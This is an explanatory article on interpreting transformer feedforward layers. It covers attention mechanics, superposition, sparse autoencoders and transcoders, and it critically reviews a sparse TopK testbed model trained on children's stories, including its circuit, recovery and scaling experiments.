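# Interpreting feedforward layers: do methods from small models work on large ones, and can they be joined with the analysis of attention?

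## How feedforward and attention layers work, and what it takes to explain them

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that alternates two types of layer. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and feedforward layers process the information at each word separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain a model's behaviour from these internal computations as well as from its inputs and outputs.

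This effort made progress on attention sooner than on feedforward layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic reverse-engineered transformers of up to two layers, but they left out the feedforward layers because they had had much less success understanding those. They wrote that feedforward layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The share is higher in some current models. The dimensions Meta gives for Muse Glimmer in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) imply that feedforward layers hold about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion parameters in the model's transformer blocks.

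One response is to build a model that is easier to explain. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with feedforward units that are mostly readable, so that researchers can check their methods against a known answer. To judge what researchers can learn from such a model about one a thousand times larger, we need to know something about how feedforward and attention layers work.

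### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (202,048 tokens in Muse Glimmer). For each token, the model looks up a learned vector called an embedding, which has 6,656 numbers in Muse Glimmer and 256 in the testbed model. At every token position, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which starts with the token's embedding. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it.

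The layers come in blocks of one attention layer followed by one feedforward layer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the order of computation. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when a block begins, then

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

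Attention at position $i$ covers only the positions up to and including $i$, because the model has to predict text it has not yet seen. After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities for the next token.

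Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and feedforward layer, and each logit is a sum of contributions from the same parts. A researcher can therefore compute how much one layer, or one small part of a layer, contributed directly to a particular word's logit. The equations above leave out one step, in which the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, by a factor that depends on everything in the sum. Researchers usually approximate this factor as a constant for a given input, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

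### Feedforward layers

A feedforward layer consists of units called neurons. In the older form of the layer, each neuron $i$ has two learned vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x).$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ measures how far the residual stream points in the direction of the key. The ReLU function, $\max(0, \cdot)$, sets negative results to zero. When the product is positive, the neuron fires, and the layer adds the value vector, multiplied by the activation $a_i$, to the residual stream. This interpretation comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which likens keys to patterns that the text may match and values to the predictions that go with them. In one example, the key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and the value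 puts most of its weight on "while" as the next word. But few predictions come from a single neuron. The study found that each layer combines hundreds of active neurons into a prediction that differs from what any one of them would produce alone.

Most current models use a gated form of the layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. A gated neuron has a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $u_i$ in place of the single key:

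$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. With the same number of parameters, this version, called SwiGLU, gave Shazeer's model a log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). He had no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated design, and Muse Glimmer uses it too.

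Gating makes neurons harder to describe. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative. Suppose that $g_i \cdot x = 3$, so that the gate gives 2.86. If $u_i \cdot x = 2$, the neuron adds 5.7 times its value vector to the residual stream. If $u_i \cdot x = -2$, it subtracts the same amount, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add. The same gated neuron may thus promote a word in one text and suppress it in another, so describing when it is active only partly explains what it does. SiLU is also almost never exactly zero, so counting the active neurons in a gated layer requires choosing a threshold.

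### Attention layers

A feedforward layer performs the same computation at every position and has no access to any other position; only attention moves information between positions. For example, Korznikov and colleagues gave the testbed model the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The likely next word is "eat" because of the word "hungry". But the model makes its prediction at the final "to", where feedforward neurons can respond to "hungry" only after an attention layer has brought information about it there.

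Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, eight in the testbed model and 32 in Muse Glimmer. Elhage and colleagues showed that the work of a head divides into two separable operations. The query-key product determines where the head reads:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

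Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices that turn the residual stream at position $i$ into a query and the residual stream at position $j$ into a key (which has nothing to do with the key of a neuron), and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these two vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the attention pattern. They add up to one for each position $i$, and they state how much the head reads from each earlier position. The value-output product determines what the head copies:

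$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

In the example, a head at "to" might put most of its weight on "hungry". The matrix $W_O W_V$ then determines which part of the information stored at "hungry" reaches "to".

The attention pattern is harder to explain than the output computed from it. Once the pattern is known, the output is a weighted sum of the vectors $x_j$, each multiplied by a fixed matrix, so it is simple to trace what moved. The pattern comes from a product of two residual streams, followed by a softmax that makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all positions.

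Heads also depend on earlier heads, as in the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the residual stream at "Potter" records that "Harry" came first. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Harry" matches that record, so the head reads from "Potter", copies it, and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. A plot of the induction head's attention pattern shows that it reads from "Potter", but not that this depends on the earlier head. Later queries, keys and values depend on the outputs of feedforward neurons in the same way.

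Real models depart from these equations. In Muse Glimmer, each group of 16 heads shares one set of keys and values, and most layers limit attention to the last 2,048 tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen 3.5 among the models that mix ordinary attention layers with "linear" ones, which do not use the softmax formula.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

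The simplest explanation of a feedforward layer would be a list of what each neuron detects and what it adds. Such a list fails for ordinary language models because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to one recognisable thing is monosemantic. Barez and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both.

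The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, a model could store three features in two dimensions by assigning them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections onto their directions are only 0.5 each, so the scheme works well only when features seldom occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere far less. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate changes with all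 three features and the second with two of them, so if the coordinates were neurons, both would be polysemantic.

Superposition would help a model that has more features to represent than dimensions to represent them in. Muse Glimmer has 19,968 neurons in each layer, three for every dimension of the residual stream, so after half of its 52 layers, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is 78 times the number of dimensions. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it.

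Individual neurons are still worth studying because the activation function acts on each one separately, so training somewhat favours lining features up with single neurons. This doesn't apply to the residual stream. One could rotate it, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

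### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that they train on the activations of a finished model. Let $y$ be the vector to explain, for instance the output of a feedforward layer. The SAE computes feature activations $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y}$, and training minimises a loss with two terms:

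$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad L_{\text{SAE}} = \| y - \hat{y} \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction meant to represent one feature, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ usually has many more columns than $y$ has dimensions. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activations, so that only a few features are active on any one input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations, a rule called TopK.

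A transcoder has the same architecture but a different task. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the vector $x$ that enters the feedforward layer and train it to predict what comes out:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad L_{\text{TC}} = \| \text{FFN}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}) \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

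An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder has to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so it must approximate the layer's computation.

This matters when researchers trace a computation through several layers. An SAE feature typically involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing the effect of one SAE feature on another across a feedforward layer requires accounting for all of those neurons. A transcoder replaces the layer, and the direct effect of a transcoder feature $p$ on a feature $q$ in a later layer, at the same position, is $f_p\,(d_p \cdot e_q)$, where $d_p$ is the direction that $p$ writes and $e_q$ is the direction to which $q$ responds. The activation $f_p$ varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights and is the same for every text.

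Transcoder features and SAE features are about equally readable. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But readability doesn't settle whether a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues stress that a feature may help to rebuild a vector without corresponding to anything the model computes, and that in an ordinary model no one can tell the difference for certain.

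### Circuits and how to test them

Explaining a behaviour takes more than knowing what single units respond to. Researchers look for a circuit, which is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce the behaviour. The units may be neurons, learned features or whole attention heads. The standard test is ablation, which means switching units off and observing what changes. Some researchers set a unit's activation to zero, while others set it to its average over a dataset, because zero can put the model into a state it never enters in normal use.

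Two scores summarise the result. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is off. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is off, so a lower score is better. Both are necessary. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but turning it off changes nothing because the other neuron still produces the answer.

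Studies calculate these scores differently, and the choice of method can change the conclusion. The following figures are invented for a 12-neuron circuit and the prompt about Jack.

| Neurons switched off | Probability of "eat" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| All neurons outside the circuit | 0.72 |
| Only the neurons in the circuit | 0.48 |
| All neurons | 0.40 |

Korznikov and colleagues divide by the probability in the intact model. This gives a faithfulness of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 and a completeness of 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60, which suggests that most of the behaviour lies outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, first subtract the score that remains when every unit is off. Faithfulness is then (0.72 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.80 and completeness is (0.48 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.20, which suggests that the circuit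 contains most of what the neurons contribute. Arora and colleagues also set ablated units to their average value instead of zero, and they score the gap between the logits of a right and a wrong answer instead of a probability.

Comparing circuit sizes requires similar care. Korznikov and colleagues look for the neurons behind a single prediction, while Arora and colleagues also look for circuits that serve a whole set of sentences of the same type. They also count a neuron once for each position at which it acts, so one neuron can appear in a circuit several times.

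### Transfer and combination

Results from the testbed model would have to carry over to models like Muse Glimmer, whose feedforward layers have about a thousand times as many parameters (20.7 billion against 21 million) but only 25 times as many neurons (1.04 million against 41,000). The testbed model has 32 neurons per dimension of its residual stream and lets eight fire per layer at each position, while Muse Glimmer has three per dimension and no such limit. A typical large model is therefore much more compressed as well as much bigger, and according to the superposition hypothesis, compression is what makes neurons polysemantic.

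Whether findings transfer from small models to large ones depends on four claims, some of which could be true and others false. The boldest is that the sparse design scales, meaning that engineers could train a large model with few active neurons, keep its performance and still interpret its neurons. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about this because of a trend across 35 small models.

Whether circuits stay small as models grow is a separate question. A dozen neurons may be enough for a prediction in a children's story because the model is sparse, or because the story is simple. Ordinary large models might also have small circuits, even if nobody ever trains a sparse model at scale.

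In the testbed model, transcoders recover the known neurons better than SAEs do. A large model has no known neurons, so researchers have to compare methods by other measures, such as how readable the features are or how much the model's predictions worsen when a learned substitute replaces the layer. A method could score best on those measures and still fail to recover the model's own units.

The remaining claim is about why neurons are polysemantic. Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrow, dense layer to imitate a wide, sparse one, and found that each neuron of the narrow layer mixes many neurons of the wide one. In a large model, researchers start with the dense layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, this layer approximates a wider, sparser one, but no one has that wider layer to compare it with.

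Combining the two kinds of layer raises a different problem. A full account of the prediction "eat" would name the features active at "hungry", the head that carries information from there to "to", the part of it that the value-output product lets through, and the neurons at "to" that respond and raise the logit of "eat". It would also have to explain why the head reads from "hungry" in the first place. Since the residual stream is a sum, the query-key score is a sum as well, with one term for every pair of a feature at the reading position and a feature at the position it reads from:

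$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_p \sum_q f_p(i)\, f_q(j)\, (W_Q d_p) \cdot (W_K d_q).$$

If 100 features are active at each of two positions, the attention score between them in one head is a sum of 10,000 terms, which the softmax then normalizes against the scores for all the other positions. Arora and colleagues avoid this calculation by holding the attention pattern fixed when they trace circuits.

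## A small language model with known feedforward neurons

To test whether a method recovers a model's real units, researchers need a model whose units they already know. Some use artificial data instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activation vectors from 3,200 known directions and tested whether SAEs could recover those directions. Others build transformers around a known circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) presents a collection of such models and criticises an older kind, which the Tracr compiler generates directly from programs. In Tracr's models, most weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

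Korznikov and colleagues wanted known units in a model that had learned from natural language. Their testbed is an ordinary small transformer with one change to its feedforward layers, which limits how many neurons can fire.

### Children's stories as training text

The model was trained on TinyStories (Eldan and Li, 2023), a corpus of short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Language models repeat themselves when given the same request many times, so each request required the story to contain a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 words. Some requests also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Given "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", for example, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder makes the roof fall.

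Small models can write well when trained on a narrow corpus. Eldan and Li's models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long, whereas general-purpose models with about 125 million parameters rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. The sentence about hungry Jack also comes from Eldan and Li, who used it to illustrate what a model must have learned to continue a text, in this case that hungry people look for food.

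This narrowness also limits what we can learn from the testbed model. Eldan and Li checked whether their models were copying, and found that most runs of four or five words in the generated stories never occur in the training data. But they could not rule out that the models follow the outline of a familiar plot and change the details. TinyStories has many stock phrases and endings, and predicting formulaic text may take fewer neurons than predicting other text. Korznikov and colleagues used only TinyStories. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) offer a more varied set of two million simple stories, and report that models trained on it are easier to interpret than models trained on TinyStories. Repeating the experiments on SimpleStories would be an easy first check.

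### Keeping only the most active neurons

In an ordinary ReLU layer, a neuron fires whenever its key matches the residual stream, even weakly. The testbed model applies the TopK rule used in SAEs directly to its feedforward neurons, so only the K most active neurons in each layer keep their activations at each token.

If a layer has four neurons and K = 2, and the dot products of the keys with the residual stream are (1.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.9), then ReLU turns these into (1.2, 0, 0.3, 0.9), and TopK turns those into (1.2, 0, 0, 0.9). The layer then adds $1.2\,v_1 + 0.9\,v_4$ to the residual stream. The third neuron's key matched the input, but two other keys matched better, so it contributes nothing. Whether a neuron fires therefore depends on the other neurons' keys as well as its own.

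The main model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers and a K of 8, so one neuron in 1,024 fires at any given token. Korznikov and colleagues argue that each neuron has to specialise because there are so many neurons and so few can fire at once. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) had already built the TopK rule into a language model in *TopK Language Models*. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a different kind of sparsity, in which most of a model's weights are zero.

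The model is built so that each feedforward layer outputs a sum of eight value vectors, and researchers can look up which eight. They can therefore check SAEs and transcoders against a known answer, since both methods try to break a vector into a few such parts. Experiments are still needed to find out whether the neurons also have recognisable meanings.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, each on about 4.9 billion tokens. They set the width multiplier M, the number of neurons per dimension of the 256-dimensional residual stream, to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and combined each width with a K of 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. TopK is known to leave some neurons untrained because they are never among the K selected. To prevent this, the researchers gave rarely active neurons new random weights every 1,000 steps. Even so, 22.9% of the neurons in the model with M = 64 and K = 8 were dead,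 meaning that they fired on fewer than one token in a million. With M = 32 and K = 8, only 3.5% were dead, and the researchers used this model for all further experiments.

Its loss on unseen stories is 1.466. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so a loss of 1.466 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.23. Eldan and Li's models of the same residual width reached 1.47 with four layers and 1.38 with eight, but the comparison is rough because they cut their vocabulary to 10,000 tokens.

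### Scoring how readable the neurons are

Korznikov and colleagues measured readability with an automated test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and describes what they have in common. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new texts, ten that make the neuron fire and ten that don't, into those two groups. The score is the share of texts it sorts correctly, averaged over 100 randomly chosen neurons. Guessing would give 0.5.

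| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (same loss as the testbed model) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (same width as the testbed model) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Testbed model, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

GPT-4o-mini thus sorts about 17 of 20 texts correctly for the testbed model and 12 for the dense model that predicts stories equally well. The sparse model is more readable even at equal loss, so being a worse language model does not fully explain its readability. The comparison at equal width shows that having more neurons accounts for only a small part of the gain.

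The dense models scored low on the automated test, so by that measure, training a small model on simple stories is not enough to make its neurons readable. Eldan and Li had suggested that small models trained on TinyStories do have readable neurons. In a model with one million parameters, they found one neuron that fired on pronouns acting as the subject of a sentence and another that fired on actions, while two neurons in the much larger GPT-2 XL had no apparent role. They called this evidence preliminary, and it covered only a handful of neurons.

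The test uses a kind of scoring that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed under the name "detection" in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They compared it with people's ratings of 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Korznikov and colleagues cite this study when they describe the test as closely aligned with human judgement, but the result supports a weaker claim. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also found that descriptions based only on a unit's strongest activations tend to miss what it does at weaker ones. The testbed scores are based on such descriptions, and the test texts lean towards strong activations, so a neuron with one clear meaning and a second that activates it more weakly could still score well.

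A high score also doesn't prove that a unit is real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B and forced the feature directions to stay close to random starting values. These features scored 0.88 on a similar test, while features trained without that constraint scored 0.90. This is less of a problem for the testbed model, whose neurons are real units whatever they score. But it may also mean that picking the few best units from a large pool makes them look readable almost automatically.

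This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because limiting the number of active neurons in an ordinary model after training does little to make them readable. When Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token, the median detection score was 0.59 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.53 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while an SAE with random weights scored 0.54. It seems to matter that the testbed model has the limit throughout training, while its neurons are still forming.

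Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand, four from each of the five layers (numbered 0 to 4), and assigned a specific concept to every one. One neuron in layer 2 fires at "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson". Another, in layer 3, fires at "from" in "tired from playing". A neuron in layer 4 shows how keys and values fit together. It fires at "sure" in "made sure", and its value vector points more strongly towards "to" than towards any other word in the vocabulary.

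Some of these labels fit only the stronger activations. A neuron in layer 3 fires most strongly at the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something beautiful – a rainbow". It also fires, at a tenth of its peak strength, at "that" in "she heard that" and at "It" in "It was foolish", where nothing surprising is about to appear. The concepts are also simple. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or long-range dependencies, so the test doesn't show whether neurons for these would be as easy to interpret.

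### Circuits for single predictions

Readable neurons would be of limited use if each prediction depended on hundreds of them, so Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single predictions. They started with the prompt about Jack, after which the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98.

They first ranked the neurons by how much each one affects this probability. They then built a circuit by beam search, which keeps several promising circuits at each step and tries adding one more neuron to each. With 11 neurons, the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Switching off these neurons thus lowers the probability of "eat" from 0.98 to about 0.19.

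The neurons form a sequence that a person can follow. In layer 0, some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others, in layers 0 and 1, respond to a character's hunger or to a named character. The remaining neurons, in layers 2 to 4, promote verbs in general and "eat" in particular. Setting the hunger neuron's activation to −5 times its value sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder". This confirms that the neuron matters for words about eating, but a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative in normal use, so the intervention puts the model into a state it would not otherwise enter.

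As a control, switching off 11 random neurons left the probability practically unchanged (a completeness of 0.998). This control is weak because a random set of 11 would contain only neurons that were already inactive about nine times out of ten. The prompt has about ten tokens, and eight neurons per layer fire at each token, so at most about 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons fire at all. Drawing the random neurons from the active ones would be a fairer comparison.

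The authors repeated the search on 15 more prompts of the same kind, allowing up to 50 neurons for each. Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95, with a median of 12 neurons. The table below shows some of the best and worst results.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed for a faithfulness of 0.95 | Completeness at that size | Neurons needed for a completeness of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
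| better | 10 | 0.04 | 9 |
| eat | 11 | 0.20 | 11 |
| door | 49 | 0.02 | 27 |
| paper | not reached | – | 18 |
| read | 10 | 0.60 | not reached |
| mirror | 3 | 0.91 | not reached |

For "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny", even 50 neurons do not reproduce the prediction "paper" to the required degree. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but "mirror" keeps 91% of its probability when those three are turned off. The median of 12 applies only to faithfulness, and for six of the 15 faithful circuits, about a third or more of the probability remains after the circuit is removed. With 20 neurons in every circuit, ten of the 16 meet both standards.

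Korznikov and colleagues attribute cases like "mirror" to redundant pathways, meaning that other neurons support the same word. Attention could also be a reason, because the procedure switches off only feedforward neurons and leaves the embeddings and attention layers running. If these alone made "mirror" likely, almost any three neurons would look faithful. The scores can't distinguish the two explanations because, unlike those of Arora and colleagues, they are not adjusted for the probability that remains when every neuron is off.

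For the same reason, the "eat" circuit is only a partial explanation. It does not identify the attention head that connects "hungry" to the final "to".

The choice of prompts also favours small circuits. The model gives the predicted word a probability of at least 0.8 in all 16 prompts, whereas most real text contains many words that are much harder to predict.

### Testing whether SAEs and transcoders find the known neurons

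Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of layer 2 and a transcoder on the same layer. Both had 8,192 features, of which eight could be active at once, the same numbers as in the layer itself.

The authors then compared the learned directions with the true ones by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. For each true vector $u_i$, they took the most similar learned vector $r_j$, and they averaged the results over all $N$ neurons:

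$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, \cos(u_i, r_j).$$

Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). The best match for the first true vector has a cosine of 0.8 and the best match for the second has 0.6, so the score is their average, 0.7. The learned vector (0.8, 0.6) is the best match for both, which the measure allows. In 256 dimensions, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so 0.24 is a more realistic lower limit than zero.

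The transcoder's output vectors scored 0.709 against the true value vectors, and the SAE's scored 0.464. The transcoder also reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Its squared error, relative to the size of the output, was about 0.01, compared with almost 0.04 for the SAE.

This is surprising because the SAE has the easier task. It receives the same vector it has to produce, whereas the transcoder has to learn which inputs lead to which outputs. The layer also satisfies the SAE's central assumption exactly, since every output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192. An SAE that used the layer's value vectors as its directions would be a valid solution, but training did not find it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it found directions that are merely convenient for rebuilding the output. The transcoder has less freedom because its features also have to become active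 on the right inputs.

A simpler explanation would be that the transcoder does better because it has the same form as the layer it imitates, including having eight active units. To test this, the authors changed the sparsity rule in both methods. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. They ran each version with three random seeds, and the scores were almost identical across seeds.

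| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder scored at least 1.5 times as high as the SAE in every version, so its lead doesn't depend on copying the TopK rule exactly. But it still partly resembles the layer it was tested on. A transcoder is also a wide, sparse feedforward layer, and in every run it had the true number of features, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. *InterpBench*'s criticism of Tracr's models also applies here to some extent, because almost all of the testbed model's neurons are inactive at any moment, unlike those in the dense layers that researchers most want to explain.

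Even the transcoder is far from a full recovery. It accounts for about 99% of the layer's output, but its cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar gap on artificial data. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. They mostly found the most frequent features. In the testbed model, common neurons may likewise have close matches and rare neurons poor ones, but an average score can't show this.

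### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

To recreate the compression that the superposition hypothesis describes, Korznikov and colleagues trained a student layer to produce the same outputs as layer 2 of the testbed model, the teacher, from the same inputs. The student had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the teacher, with no limit on how many could fire. Its relative error was 0.078.

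They then measured how the neurons of the two layers correspond. For each teacher neuron, they averaged the activation of every student neuron over the inputs on which the teacher neuron fires, and scaled these averages to sum to one. About 20 of the 1,024 student neurons accounted for 80% of each teacher neuron's total, and about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's total. One student neuron combined four unrelated teacher neurons, which promote body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

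The contrast between 20 and 150, which Korznikov and colleagues regard as the expected sign of superposition, follows largely from the sizes of the two layers. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons maps to 20 student neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons must correspond to 160 teacher neurons on average. The low figure of 20 is stronger evidence, because if each teacher neuron were spread evenly over the student's whole layer, reaching 80% would take about 820 neurons.

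The weights support the same conclusion. For each student neuron, the authors averaged the vectors of all the teacher neurons, weighted by their shares, and compared the result with the student neuron's vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.60 for both keys and values, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the correspondence between student and teacher neurons. A polysemantic neuron's weights are therefore roughly a mixture of the weights of the simpler neurons it replaces.

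The authors also find that teacher neurons that often fire together map to similar sets of student neurons. The distance between their shares averages 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for neurons that tend not to fire together. The authors conclude that the student merges features that occur together. But this result is harder to interpret, because the shares are averages over the inputs on which a teacher neuron fires. Two neurons that fire on many of the same inputs would have similar averages even if the student kept them apart.

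The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons of the kind the hypothesis describes, but not that ordinary models acquire theirs in the same way. The student learned only to copy a layer that was already sparse, whereas an ordinary dense layer learns to predict text. The dense model with M = 4 from the grid of 35 models could be used to investigate this, because it also has 1,024 neurons per layer but learned directly from the stories. If its neurons were similar mixtures of the testbed model's neurons, the case for superposition would be much stronger.

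### What sparsity costs

If a sparse model is so much easier to read, the obvious question is how much performance it gives up. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their grid of models:

$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}.$$

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as the layer becomes wider and as more neurons can fire, but width has the larger effect. For the testbed model, with M = 32 and K = 8, the first factor is $32^{-0.038} = 0.877$ and the second is $8^{-0.015} = 0.969$. The predicted loss is therefore 1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969, or about 1.44, and the observed loss is 1.466.

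The formula also gives the extra width needed to offset greater sparsity. If K falls from 64 to 8, M must grow by a factor of $8^{0.015/0.038}$, or about 2.3, to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues consider this increase modest. They point out that mixture-of-experts models already make their feedforward layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in computation, and conclude that very sparse, interpretable models may not have to perform worse.

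The factor of 2.3 is uncertain. It could be as low as 1.9 or as high as 3.0 at the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents. The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss across the grid, but the differences it is used to predict are small. Cutting K from 64 to 8 changes the predicted loss by about 3%, or 0.045, while the prediction for the testbed model is off by 0.025, more than half that change. All 35 models used the same random seed, so there is no way to tell how much of such an error is due to chance.

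More importantly, the factor of 2.3 comes from comparing one sparse model with another, but engineers deciding whether to build a sparse model would want to compare it with a dense one. The dense model that matches the testbed model's loss has M = 4, so the testbed model needs eight times as many feedforward neurons and feedforward parameters to predict stories equally well. The comparison with mixture-of-experts models is also imperfect, because those models save computation by skipping most of their feedforward blocks, whereas the testbed model has to compute every neuron's activation before it can select the eight largest.

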